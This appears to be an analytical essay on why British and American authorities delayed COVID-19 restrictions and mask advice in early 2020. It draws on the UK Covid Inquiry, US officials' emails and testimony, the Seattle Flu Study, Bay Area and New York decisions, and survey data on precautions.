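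Half-term, a week's school holiday, fell in mid-February. Neither the Cabinet nor COBR, the government's emergency committee, met that week, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. Farrar went on his family's annual ski trip to Austria, although he spent much of the week on the phone. He later wrote that families like his were bringing the virus home from half-term trips to northern Italy. The lack of meetings shows that nobody in government was treating the virus as an emergency, but it is weak evidence that nobody was worried, since Farrar kept to his holiday plans three weeks after predicting a pandemic.

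Johnson first chaired COBR on the virus on 2 March, more than a week after the outbreak in Lombardy came to light. On 12 March the government said it was moving from containing the virus to delaying its spread. Around 13 March, SAGE realised that infections were growing much faster than it had thought. On 16 March Johnson advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and told whole households to stay at home if anyone in them had symptoms. A week later he made staying at home a legal requirement.

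### Misplaced confidence

The Inquiry blamed part of the delay on misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care and on a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. The BBC reported the Inquiry's finding that Johnson had been too ready to believe the virus would come to nothing and was busy with other matters. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes Hallett describing the mood in February as "scepticism".

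These failures came from mistaken beliefs, and social permission had little to do with them. A minister who thinks there is a good plan has no private worry to suppress. Social permission would have mattered more if officials had known that the plan was useless and had been afraid to admit it. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020, told The Spectator that officials who thought they had the best pandemic plan in the world "suddenly admitted" that there was none, as UnHerd (2025) reported. If he is right, the officials had misled themselves as well as their ministers.

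Britain also lacked the means to act early, as South Korea had. No part of the country had a standing system for large-scale testing and tracing. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019–20. The government later allocated £37 billion to the test and trace service it had to build during the pandemic. Ministers could have started building it in February, but they had little reason to because they believed they were ready.

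In some places the warnings did not reach the people who had to act on them, for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. Nobody from the Welsh government attended SAGE until 11 February, because the first invitations had gone to a scientific adviser whose job did not cover health. Public Health Wales normally spoke to ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, told the Inquiry that hearing its views more directly might have changed what his government did. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser was ill from 12 February to 23 March, and nobody summarised SAGE's papers for ministers.

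### "Behavioural fatigue"

At a press conference on 9 March, Whitty said that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigue" and find it hard to keep going. On 12 March he attributed the idea to behavioural science, saying that people start with good intentions but their enthusiasm might run out "just at about the peak", when it was needed most. He concluded that the government should act at the last reasonable moment.

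The argument for delaying restrictions assumes that people's patience is limited and starts to run out once restrictions begin. It also assumes that the epidemic will peak at roughly the same time whatever the government does, so patience is best saved for then. That makes sense if the aim is only to flatten the epidemic, not to stop it. But if restrictions are strict enough to make infections fall, the peak comes soon after the government imposes them, and waiting makes it higher. Timing restrictions for the peak also requires knowing how far the epidemic has progressed, which Whitty and his colleagues did not know.

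SAGE set up a subgroup of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, on 13 February, and the group first met on 24 February. Its chair, the psychologist James Rubin, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Whitty's remarks had not come from him or from SPI-B. He said the group had studied the difficulties of particular behaviours, such as isolating at home, but had never proposed a general law of fatigue. Rubin raised the matter at SAGE the day after Whitty's second press conference. SAGE concluded that fatigue was not a valid reason to delay, and Rubin made sure the minutes recorded this.

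Whitty's defence at that meeting was that people take fewer precautions as they come to feel safer. Rubin accepted the general point but expected the virus to keep people worried for a long time. The same day David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, a former Cabinet Office unit, emailed Whitty evidence from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Compliance had waned then, but the passage he sent gave several causes, including hot nights indoors and the end of compulsion. Rubin replied with polling from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when public worry had levelled off during the second wave. He added that this was a poor parallel because people knew by then that swine flu was mild.

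On 16 March, behavioural scientists urged the government in an open letter to publish its evidence for fatigue or think again. Susan Michie, a health psychologist on SPI-B, told the Inquiry that the term did not exist in her field's theories or measurements. Nobody has established where Whitty got the idea. Halpern denied in April 2020 that it came from him, and said his team had pressed Whitty and Vallance for earlier measures. Rubin's best guess at the time was that the term was a "rather clumsy attempt at a metaphor by a non-psychologist".

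It is also uncertain how much the fear of fatigue delayed the lockdown. Vallance assured Rubin on 14 March that behavioural science had not delayed a lockdown, but Whitty had twice publicly given fatigue as a reason for waiting. Hallett thought that having several behavioural teams in government had made it unclear who was accountable for behavioural advice. She also found that the stay-at-home slogan was effective in getting people to comply with the first lockdown. This finding is evidence against the fear of fatigue, but it does not show how people would have behaved if the order had come earlier, with fewer deaths in the news.

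Worry about fatigue was a concern about the practical drawbacks of acting early. Whitty treated public patience as something the government could use only once, and nothing in his remarks or Rubin's evidence suggests that he was afraid of looking alarmist. Like the fear of causing panic, worry about fatigue leads officials to hold back because of a guess about how the public will react. Such guesses are easy to make and hard to check in time, so they are a convenient justification for anyone who would rather wait for other reasons.

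### Herd immunity

A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If an infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the threshold for herd immunity is 1 − 1/*R*. With Farrar's estimates of 2.5 to 3 for *R*, the threshold is between 60 and 67 per cent of the population. An unchecked epidemic infects more people than the threshold before it dies out, so a worst case of 80 per cent was plausible.

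On 13 March Vallance told BBC radio that the aim was to lower and broaden the peak rather than suppress it completely, while building up some herd immunity. Two days later Hancock wrote that herd immunity was neither the government's goal nor its policy, which people have disputed ever since. Cummings maintains that government experts expected the country to reach natural herd immunity by September and based their plans on that. Phillips agrees with Cummings in *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1* and recommends an article by Christopher Snowden that contrasts scientists' evidence to the Inquiry with what they had said on television at the time.

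Much of the dispute is over whether herd immunity was an aim or a forecast. An adviser who thinks nobody can stop an epidemic will expect it to end in herd immunity, whether or not they want it to. The difference hardly matters for the timing of restrictions, because strict early measures look wasteful in both cases to an adviser who expects the virus to come back when the measures end. In his email about the 1918 pandemic, Halpern also drew Whitty's attention to a passage on its second peak.

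Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London whose modelling influenced the change of policy, told The Times in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had not thought they could get away with a lockdown like China's in Europe until Italy imposed one. This is unusually direct evidence for the permission account, and it comes from one of the scientists involved. He appears to describe a belief about what was possible rather than a failure of nerve, though such beliefs can depend on what other countries have dared to do. Italy also provided real evidence that people in a European democracy would obey such an order and that the virus could overwhelm hospitals in a rich country.

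### Waiting for other countries

According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that Whitty did not want Britain to be "the first country to abandon containment" and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. Containment meant finding cases and tracing their contacts, and the next stage was to slow the virus's spread through the whole population. Hallett judged his approach wrong, given how widely the virus was already spreading.

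Of the reasons on the list, Whitty's comes closest to a lack of permission, because his condition for moving depended on other people and not on the virus. The government announced the new stage on 12 March, the day after WHO used the word "pandemic" and apparently before SAGE had grasped how fast infections were growing. The timing looks like a cascade, but there are other possible explanations. A country that stops tracing contacts may export more cases, so waiting for WHO could have been a courtesy to its neighbours. The Inquiry also found that SAGE's experts didn't advise a change of approach because they did not know how far the virus had spread.

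Cummings described the same habit at the top of government, telling The Spectator that there was "no hypothetical world" in which Johnson would have gone against the policies of other European governments. Following its neighbours discouraged Britain from acting in February, but pushed it towards action once Italy, Spain and France had all locked down, as they had by 23 March.

Fear may also have kept people quiet inside the government. The Inquiry described a "toxic and chaotic" culture at its centre, and found that Cummings had contributed to an atmosphere of fear and mutual suspicion in Downing Street. Such an atmosphere might well have discouraged junior officials from saying that the plan was inadequate, but the finding covers the whole pandemic and does not identify anyone who stayed silent in February. The best-documented pressure on outside advisers came in May and June 2020, when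 senior officials warned Rubin that the government might stop trusting his committee, SPI-B, after several members had criticised policy in public or joined an independent group.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. She said the evidence suggested that this would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from modelling in Ferguson's evidence and a paper by his colleagues. Such models simulate people catching the virus and then recovering, going into hospital or dying. The modellers adjust the transmission rate over time until the simulated epidemic matches the real one, then move the drop in transmission to an earlier date and run the simulation again.

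The result depends on untestable assumptions, above all that people would have cut their contacts as sharply a week earlier, when fewer had died. GB News's *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also objected to the statement in the Inquiry's summary that modelling had "established" that deaths "would have been reduced". When the regulator asked what had been modelled, Ferguson said that both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March began a week earlier in the simulation, so some of the benefit came from the milder voluntary measures. To save the 23,000, the government would therefore have had to ask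 people to keep apart on 9 March, the day Whitty first warned about fatigue.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" had been too definitive, and that the full report had said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He stood by the conclusion about timing, which rested on all the evidence rather than one model.

An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) went further and called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a review of many studies in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. But an average over many countries' lockdowns, early and late, is a poor guide to the effect of locking down a week earlier in England in March 2020. The Imperial scenario also counts the effect of people keeping apart before the law required it. If infections were doubling every five days or faster, then by simple arithmetic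 a week's head start would prevent more than 48 per cent of them. It is therefore much more certain that acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths than by how much. The estimate also covers only the first wave, and the Inquiry did not claim that fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic.

Hallett's other counterfactual is more hopeful but harder to test. She thought the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary if the voluntary measures of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases. Ministers gave those measures only a week, and infections take longer than that to show up in hospital figures, so Johnson had to order the lockdown before anyone could tell whether the measures were working. Hallett rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. She wrote that by then they had no choice, because of their own failures.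 A government worried about looking alarmist would also have needed less courage to ask people early on to work from home than to order them to stay there.

### Cummings's reply and the government's response

Cummings had turned down an offer to comment on the Inquiry's findings before publication, calling the offer "insider corruption". On the day the report came out, he accused the Inquiry of "coverups and rewriting history" in a post of almost 2,000 words. He wrote that scientists and other experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020, and that they had "advised us to do almost nothing" and argued against any serious restrictions.

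The Inquiry's findings support part of this. SAGE's members were cautious about a lockdown, government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and Whitty wanted to wait for the WHO. But "almost nothing" is too strong if Halpern's team was pressing for earlier measures, as he said in a private email to Rubin weeks later. Cummings also had reason to shift the blame, since the Inquiry had criticised him harshly, though it found that he had warned Johnson in March that London needed a lockdown to keep its hospitals from collapsing.

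If Cummings is broadly right, ministers who waited were following their experts' recommendations, and acting sooner would have meant overruling them. A politician who did that over a disease with few British cases would have looked foolish to almost everyone. Lack of social permission could therefore have stopped a worried minister from acting, but the Inquiry's account of February contains far more optimism than suppressed worry. Hallett also criticised ministers for repeatedly saying they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that SAGE's advice alone determined their decisions.

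A different government responded to the Inquiry in March 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), ministers acknowledged their predecessors' "failure to respond quickly enough" and broadly agreed with Hallett's 19 recommendations. They had already revised the government's crisis handbook, which now recommends separate Cabinet committees for strategy and operations, and had drawn up plans setting out who decides what in each kind of catastrophe. The main improvements they list do not include a pre-agreed trigger that would require ministers to act.

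The government also promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable in future emergencies. In 2020, regular publication began only on 29 May. Rubin thought earlier publication would have let other academics catch mistakes, and it might have exposed the lack of evidence for fatigue before Whitty relied on it. But the government reserved the right to withhold advice if sharing it could lead to "unintended or harmful outcomes", so a future minister could still withhold a warning for fear of causing panic.

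## American health officials and the San Francisco Bay Area

British ministers mostly seem to have believed their own reassurances. In the United States, emails, memos and recordings from early 2020 show that some people in and around the government were much more worried than its public statements suggested.

### Warnings inside the government

On 28 January, Carter Mecher, a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told colleagues by email that WHO and the CDC were "behind the curve". "You guys made fun of me, screaming to close the schools," he wrote, and said he was now screaming to close the universities as well. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020) quotes the emails, which The New York Times had obtained under freedom of information law. Mecher had helped write federal pandemic plans in the mid-2000s that relied on closing schools, so he was probably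 referring to an old argument.

The thread linked federal health officials with outside experts, who nicknamed it Red Dawn after a 1984 film about an invasion of the United States. In February, Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, invited more people to join. Good Morning America's *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save* quotes a description of the exchanges as "raw and straight", and reports that some officials seemed to first learn of developments from them. American Oversight's *We Are Flying Blind* reports that the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, received several of the messages. On 25 February, Mecher shared a chart projecting as many as 1.7 million American deaths, roughly the number expected if half the population caught the virus and 1 per cent of them died.

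The emails show private alarm well before public statements, but the people who were alarmed were mostly not the ones making those statements. Mecher was blunt with everyone on the email list but had no power to close a university. The officials who could have acted do not seem to have shared his certainty, so the emails are weak evidence that anyone in charge was hiding their concern.

Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, warned about the virus in two official memos. On 29 January he told the National Security Council that it could kill more than half a million Americans and cost close to $6 trillion. On 23 February he told the president that as many as 2 million could die. According to Axios' *Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January* (2020), the council circulated both memos around the White House and several agencies. Axios (2020) also reported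 that Trump later said he "didn't see" them but had done "more or less" what Navarro suggested by restricting travel from China, starting on 2 February.

Navarro was willing to look alarmist, and some colleagues thought he was. The Week's *Trump trade adviser Peter Navarro started warning about a deadly pandemic* quotes an official who took the January memo as "an alarmist attempt" to promote an "anti-China agenda". The suspicion was reasonable, since Navarro had long wanted tougher policies towards China and his first proposal was an immediate ban on travel from there. A warning is weaker evidence when its author would have favoured the remedy anyway, but the suspicion was also a convenient reason not to check his estimates.

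### What Trump told Woodward

Trump's interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward come closer to showing a gap between what one person said privately and publicly. On 7 February, Trump told Woodward that the virus "goes through air" and was deadlier than "even your strenuous flus", according to Good Morning America. In March he said of the threat, "I still like playing it down", explaining that he did not want to create a panic. Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020) reproduces both conversations. Between the two, Trump kept telling the public that the virus was under control and posed little risk, as the fact-checker Jon Greenberg notes in *McEnany says Trump never downplayed the virus* (2020).

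The February recording is less damning than it first sounds, because Trump also told Woodward that he expected China's president, Xi Jinping, to have the outbreak "in good shape". Someone can consistently believe that a virus is deadly and that it will stay in China. The March remark is harder to reconcile with the public statements, but in it Trump gave a reason for them that was unrelated to looking foolish.

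It is unclear whether fear of panic was the real reason. The administration was making some preparations, which is consistent with worrying only about panic. By 25 February it had asked Congress for $2.5 billion, not far below the "at least $3 billion" in Navarro's second memo. But Trump also faced an election that November. An internal CDC slide from 24 February mentions White House worries that an outbreak could affect the election. A CDC official later testified that she thought the slide only summarised news stories, so it may not be inside evidence of a political motive.

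### Messonnier's warning

That official was Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases and was its main spokesperson on the virus. On 25 February she told reporters that spread within the United States was "not so much a question of if" but of when. According to the CDC's transcript (2020), she said that disruption to everyday life might be severe and that she had told her children so over breakfast. She had also called the local school superintendent to ask about plans for teaching online. She advised families to think about childcare and businesses to think about working from home.

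Messonnier said the spread could be mild or very severe, and hoped that people would later feel they had over-prepared. When a reporter asked about the change of tone, she replied that the CDC had been planning for a severe outbreak for weeks, but that the spread in other countries had raised its concern.

Messonnier gave congressional investigators a fuller explanation in October 2021, saying that she and her communications team had made "a conscious effort to personalize the message" (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Nancy Messonnier*, 2021). Her earlier briefings had also told people to prepare, but she thought they had not connected with the public in the same way. The breakfast conversation contained no evidence about the virus, but it was useful because people who took precautions could now cite a senior official who had told the press she was doing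 the same for her own family.

The S&P 500 fell about 3 per cent that day. It had fallen slightly more the day before, after the news from Italy, so Messonnier's briefing cannot have started the crash. Trump was still angry. Messonnier testified that she knew this, but could not remember whether she had heard it from colleagues or the news. Over the next few days she spoke by phone with the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, and the health secretary, Alex Azar, for about ten minutes each. A government lawyer stopped her from telling the investigators what either man had said. She said that she was upset after Azar's call, but that she could not explain why without revealing its contents.

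Other officials quickly offered reassurance. Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, said on television that the virus was contained, "pretty close to airtight". *Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread* points out that this was two days after Navarro's second memo, though Kudlow said in May that "virtually no one" could have predicted the spread. Azar and others held a second briefing on the afternoon of the 25th. Messonnier thought it presented the same facts as hers, but perhaps with less urgency. Her warning might have made it common knowledge that preparing was respectable, but anyone who wanted permission to wait could now cite the White House.

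It is less clear that the government punished her. Messonnier testified that nobody told her to tone down her language and that she knew of no action against her. The process for approving statements changed after her briefing, though she did not know who had ordered the change. She gave several more briefings, but after 9 March the CDC held none until 12 June. She said that the White House had taken over public communication, which she considered normal in a growing epidemic. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Messonnier, Birx Detail Political Interference In Coronavirus Response* (2021), however, summarises the investigators' evidence as showing that her warning led to fewer media appearances by the agency. Both accounts may be true. A colleague watching at the time could not have told an ordinary handover from a reprimand, and could easily have learned to be more careful.

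Messonnier was also too optimistic when she said that the country had very few cases and "no spread in the community". A day earlier, the CDC's modelling team had written in an internal presentation that the United States had probably missed some imported cases, for example around New York. The agency was testing mainly people who had travelled to affected areas and their close contacts, so it could find few other infections. Its test kits had been faulty, and only 12 state or local health departments could run the test.

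### Testing without approval

Researchers in Seattle could have looked for these missing infections earlier. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs across the region to track influenza. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist on the team, asked permission to test the swabs for the new virus, but every relevant authority refused, according to The Independent. She waited a couple of weeks, saw the virus spreading outside China, and began testing without approval in late February.

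A sample tested positive on 27 February, the University of Washington reports, and the team passed the result to the health authorities. Epidemiologists then compared small genetic differences between samples and estimated that the virus had been spreading undetected for six weeks. They thought hundreds of people in the Seattle area probably had it. California had reported a case of local spread shortly before, according to ProPublica's *Internal Emails Show How Chaos at the CDC Slowed the Early Response*, but the Seattle estimate showed how large an outbreak could grow before anyone noticed. The study projected that infections would double every six days without intervention, so they would have grown about fivefold during a two-week wait.

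Regulators had reasons to refuse. The team's laboratory was cleared to use its results for research but not to diagnose patients, and the Food and Drug Administration had not approved its test. A wrong result could send an infected person back to work. Regulators wanted the researchers to agree a new procedure for disclosing results, which the researchers said would take months. GeekWire reported that on 9 March state regulators, citing federal Medicare rules, told them to "stop testing altogether". The team soon found a way to continue its research. By then it estimated that about 1,100 people in the area had caught the virus, compared with 190 confirmed cases.

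Legal permission was the obstacle here. Chu had asked openly, which someone afraid of looking alarmist would avoid, and a signature would have ended the wait. The researchers had some social permission, since their ethics board decided that it would be unethical not to test and report results in an emergency, according to InnovATEBIO's *Now playing in Seattle*. Regulators stopped them anyway. South Korea had a faster legal route, and its officials got private laboratories testing within ten days.

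Social pressure may still have affected the regulators. People could have blamed them for approving a test that gave false results, but not for infections that no one had found. There is no direct evidence that this influenced them, and they may simply have been applying the existing rules. Chu's decision to go ahead also took nerve, whatever the ethics board thought, because she risked trouble with the agencies that oversee medical research, which is a more serious threat than ridicule from colleagues.

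### San Francisco and its neighbours

San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, admits that she did not want to hear about the virus at first. "I was trying to will it not to hit," she told ProPublica for *Two Coasts. One Virus*, the fullest account of how California and New York reached their decisions. Her chief of staff and her director of public health, Grant Colfax, kept bringing up the virus. Colfax told her that the hospitals would not cope if the city did nothing, and she opened an emergency operations centre on 27 January.

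On 23 February, Colfax read the latest figures on his phone during a drive home and called a staff meeting from the car. Two days later Breed declared an emergency, although no resident had tested positive. The declaration let her reassign city employees and spend money without waiting for legislators. Breed worried that it could cause panic, hurt tourism and worsen hostility towards Chinatown, where xenophobic attacks had already taken place, but she signed because she trusted her advisers.

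In the following weeks she banned gatherings of more than 1,000 people, then of more than 100. She came to think the numbers were arbitrary, since no data could show why 100 was safer than 50. On 14 March she texted Gavin Newsom, California's governor, that the city needed to close. He told her to coordinate with the surrounding counties, whose health officials were already preparing to act and ready to make the announcement on their own.

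California law lets county health officers, who are doctors, issue orders against a contagious disease on their own authority. Sara Cody, the health officer of Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco, led a joint effort by the Bay Area's health officers. Her county had declared an emergency about two weeks before San Francisco did. On 16 March, six counties and the city of Berkeley, with nearly 7 million residents in total, ordered people to stay at home from the next day except for essential purposes. Santa Clara County had more than 100 known cases, while San Francisco had just under 40 and no deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom extended the same restrictions to the whole state on 19 March.

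Acting together had practical advantages. Many people in the Bay Area live in one county and work in another, so an order in San Francisco alone would have left its commuters exposed elsewhere and sent diners to restaurants across the county line. Testing was also still scarce, which made a neighbouring county's case count useful evidence, and San Francisco could respond to Santa Clara's larger outbreak before having a similar one itself.

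The joint order probably also made it easier for each county to go first. A health officer who closed one county alone would have had to explain why the neighboring one was open, whereas seven simultaneous orders made the decision look like standard medical advice. Mark Ghaly, California's health secretary, told ProPublica that the state had wanted the counties to show that they could go further than it had, and that he thought this helped other Californians get used to the idea. If so, state officials deliberately started a small cascade. But Ghaly was speaking in the spring, when California's early results looked good and officials had reason to describe their decisions as planned.

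### New York

On 2 March, the day after New York's first confirmed case, Mayor Bill de Blasio encouraged residents on Twitter to "get out on the town despite Coronavirus". The journalist Charles Duhigg quoted the tweet in an article that the blog dagblog excerpted. De Blasio declared an emergency on 12 March, 16 days after Breed, when the city had 95 cases.

De Blasio's health department had been trying to change his mind since late February. Its staff had used a model by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch to simulate the spread from 25 infected people arriving from Wuhan in January. The middle result of 50 runs was perhaps 100,000 cases by April. Staff briefed the mayor's senior aides on 6 March but failed to persuade them. A city official wrote at the time that the mayor "does not want to believe" the virus was spreading silently.

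The same official's notes contain the best evidence in these American cases of people who were worried and kept quiet in public. According to the notes, de Blasio had stopped the health commissioner and her deputy for infectious diseases from speaking freely for three days. Staff discussed how to do what they thought necessary "without getting fired". Several planned to have a senior colleague call for school closures on live television and dare the mayor to dismiss him. They feared seeming disloyal and losing their jobs rather than their colleagues' disapproval, since alarm had become the ordinary view within the department. The notes come from one anonymous person, and de Blasio's spokeswoman said the administration knew nothing of a rebellion, but the official wrote them before anyone knew how bad the outbreak would be.

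De Blasio did listen to another expert, Mitchell Katz, who ran the city's public hospitals. On 10 March, Katz told the mayor's aides that there was "no proof that closures will help stop the spread". He expected large numbers of people to catch the virus and more than 99 per cent of them to recover. In a city of more than 8 million, that still allowed for tens of thousands of deaths. The mayor was choosing between experts, and Katz's advice let him keep the city open without ignoring medical opinion.

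By 17 March de Blasio had come round to asking people to stay at home, but the state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, insisted that no city could impose this without state approval. Breed had sent de Blasio a copy of her order. Cuomo said the phrase "shelter-in-place" would only frighten people, and one of his officials later defended the slower pace by saying, "You go too fast, and you scare the hell out of people." Cuomo announced a statewide order on 19 March, which took effect on the 22nd. By then the state had 15,000 confirmed cases, and the number was doubling every three or four days. At that rate, infections would have grown about three- or fourfold in the six days since the Bay Area's announcement.

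Governor Cuomo and Mayor de Blasio had been rivals for years, and the state health department had stopped sharing information with the city's in late February. Disbelief, divided powers and fear of causing panic explain most of New York's delay, without assuming that embarrassment played a part. But one of Cuomo's officials did touch on how early action looks when he told ProPublica that the state could have closed in November, "When there were no cases. For nothing."

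### How much the timing mattered

By mid-May, New York City had almost 20,000 deaths, about 2,400 per million residents. San Francisco had 35, about 40 per million. Six days probably don't explain the whole difference. New York has crowded subways and a larger share of poor and Black residents, who were at higher risk. Studies of the virus's genome suggest that people brought it to California about eight times and to New York as many as 100 times, according to Live Science's *Why are so many people dying of COVID-19 in New York City?*. If infections double every three days, starting with about twelve times as many puts an epidemic about eleven days ahead.

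Los Angeles is a useful check because it had no stay-at-home order until 19 March, only three days before New York's took effect. *COVID-19 took different tolls on Los Angeles, New York* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that by mid-June, Los Angeles County's death rate was a tenth of New York City's, which was about 2,700 per million. If the epidemic doubled every three days, a three-day delay would account for a factor of two. Most of the difference must therefore have had other causes, probably including how far the virus had already spread when each place acted. This does not excuse the delay, since it means that New York needed to act before California.

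Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, estimated in April that stay-at-home orders ten days earlier might have cut New York's deaths by 50 to 80 per cent, according to WGLT (2020). The next month Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University published a more detailed estimate for the whole country. They modelled the virus's spread within and between 3,142 counties, using data on commuting and phone locations. Using much the same method as the British estimate, they then reran the model with the changes in transmission seen from 15 March moved one or two weeks earlier.

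| Deaths avoided by 3 May 2020 | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35,287 (54 per cent) | 58,332 (89 per cent) |
| New York metropolitan area | 18,543 (86 per cent) | 21,319 (98 per cent) |

More than half the deaths avoided in the one-week scenario are in the New York area. The 86 per cent cut there from acting one week earlier implies that infections were doubling about every two and a half days, a little faster than confirmed cases were doubling in late March. If infections doubled every three and a half days, simple arithmetic gives a cut of 75 per cent, so the New York figure is on the high side but not absurd.

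Like the British estimate, this one assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when New York's mayor had only just told residents to go out. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that compliance might have lagged because people were less aware of the risk. The model also treats all changes in behaviour together. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the study, objected that this makes the results less useful because they cannot show how much came from closing schools and how much from people choosing to stay at home. The reviewers also thought the findings applied mainly to large cities. The count stops on 3 May, so it includes some deaths that earlier action might only have postponed.

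## Face masks in Europe and North America

People who wore masks to the shops in early 2020 showed strangers that they were worried, so masks are a good test of whether fear of looking afraid delayed visible precautions more than hidden ones.

In March 2020, the polling company YouGov found that fewer than 10 per cent of people wore face masks in almost every European country it surveyed, and in the United States and Canada. The share of Britons who were afraid of catching the virus doubled from 24 to 48 per cent between 1 and 20 March. If fewer than 10 per cent of Britons wore masks, at least 38 per cent were afraid but did not wear one.

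The gap between people's private worry and their public behaviour looks like the one the permission account predicts, but it could have other causes. A frightened person might have gone without a mask out of embarrassment, but also because health officials were telling healthy people not to wear one or because shops had few to sell.

### The official advice

On 29 January, WHO's *Advice on the use of masks* (2020) said that people without symptoms did not need a medical mask, because there was no evidence that it protected them. It recommended masks for people with symptoms and for anyone in the same room as a suspected case. WHO also warned that wearing masks unnecessarily would waste money, strain supplies and create "a false sense of security" that could lead people to neglect washing their hands. It advised against cloth masks "under any circumstance". WHO reissued the guidance on 19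 March, according to *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020), a page from PAHO, its regional office for the Americas.

The CDC also recommended masks only for health workers, carers and people with symptoms. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted, "Seriously people- STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them (10News, 2020). These claims can both be true, since nurses spend much more time near sick patients than shoppers do. Adams did not explain this, and many readers saw a contradiction.

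The advice that only sick people should wear masks may also have created some of the embarrassment, because others would assume that anyone wearing one was infected. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this point in Conversations with Tyler's *Zeynep Tufekci on the Sociology of The Moment* (2021), arguing that officials could not expect sick people to "paint a target on themselves".

### "Not proven" and "not effective"

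Scott Alexander reviewed the research in *Face Masks* (Slate Star Codex, 23 March 2020). Both sides agreed that surgical masks help to stop sick people from infecting others, but they disagreed about whether the masks protect the wearer.

Nine randomised trials had tested masks in households where someone had flu. Families asked to wear masks had no fewer new infections than families who were not asked, but only about a fifth of the people asked wore them with any consistency. Three trials also looked separately at people who had followed the instructions, and all three found a benefit. This is weaker evidence, because those people may also have washed their hands more. Alexander also described a flight from New York to China during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. None of the roughly 15 passengers known to have worn masks throughout caught the disease, compared with 9 of about 26 who had not.

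Alexander had suspected the CDC of lying to save masks for hospitals. He apologised after finding that it had given the same advice in 2009, long before there was a shortage. He now suggested that doctors, after a century of fighting quacks, demand such strong proof that they treat "not proven effective" as "not effective". He compared this to a court's verdict of "not guilty", which may only mean that nobody proved the charge. He also suggested that the CDC might have been judging whether recommending masks worked, and the household trials had shown that it did not, because most people ignored the recommendation. He had found no document explaining the agency's reasoning and said he was not sure of either explanation.

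In a later post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that officials should have weighed the drawbacks of masks against their benefits. If masks had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of working, wearing "some silly cloth" was an easy way to fight a pandemic. The argument works when masks are plentiful, but medical masks were scarce in March, and Alexander had asked readers not to buy them while hospitals were short. Homemade masks avoided that problem, but there was less evidence that they worked. In *SSC Journal Club* (2020), he worried about the only randomised trial of cloth masks, whose conclusion was that they were probably harmful.

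If Alexander's main explanation is right, officials were applying a strict rule about evidence, not hiding a belief that masks worked. Such a rule also affects what experts feel able to say in public, since a doctor who recommended masks in February risked sounding like a quack.

### Masks compared with other precautions

For *Behaviours and attitudes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Perrotta, Grow and colleagues surveyed 71,612 people in seven European countries and the United States between 13 March and 19 April 2020, recruiting them through Facebook advertisements.

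| Precaution | Lowest share | Highest share | Easy for others to see? | Usual official advice in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping more distance from people | 93% (United States) | 98% (Italy) | Yes | For |
| Washing hands more often | 87% (Germany) | 94% (Spain) | Mostly not | For |
| Using hand sanitiser more often | 50% (Germany) | 72% (United States) | Sometimes | For |
| Wearing a mask | 7% (Netherlands) | 60% (Italy) | Yes | Against, for healthy people |
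| Stocking up on food or medicine | 18% (United Kingdom) | 31% (United States) | Mostly not | Mostly against |

Official advice explains these figures better than how visible a precaution was, because people mostly did what officials asked and avoided what they discouraged. Almost everyone kept their distance, even though others could see them doing it, and few stocked up, which is easy to hide. However, some respondents may not have wanted to admit to hoarding, and lockdowns made it hard not to keep a distance. A ban on handshakes had been news in February, but a month later avoiding them was ordinary good manners, so a visible precaution could quickly stop feeling awkward once officials supported it.

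Mask-wearing then rose much faster in some countries than in others. The April figures below come from Ipsos' *More people say they're wearing masks to protect themselves from COVID-19* and the May figures from YouGov's *Britons are far less likely to don protective facial coverings*. The two companies worded their questions differently, so small changes between April and May mean little.

| Country | 9–12 April 2020 | May 2020 |
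|---|---|---|
| Italy | 81% | 85% |
| France | 34% | 79% |
| Germany | 20% | 64% |
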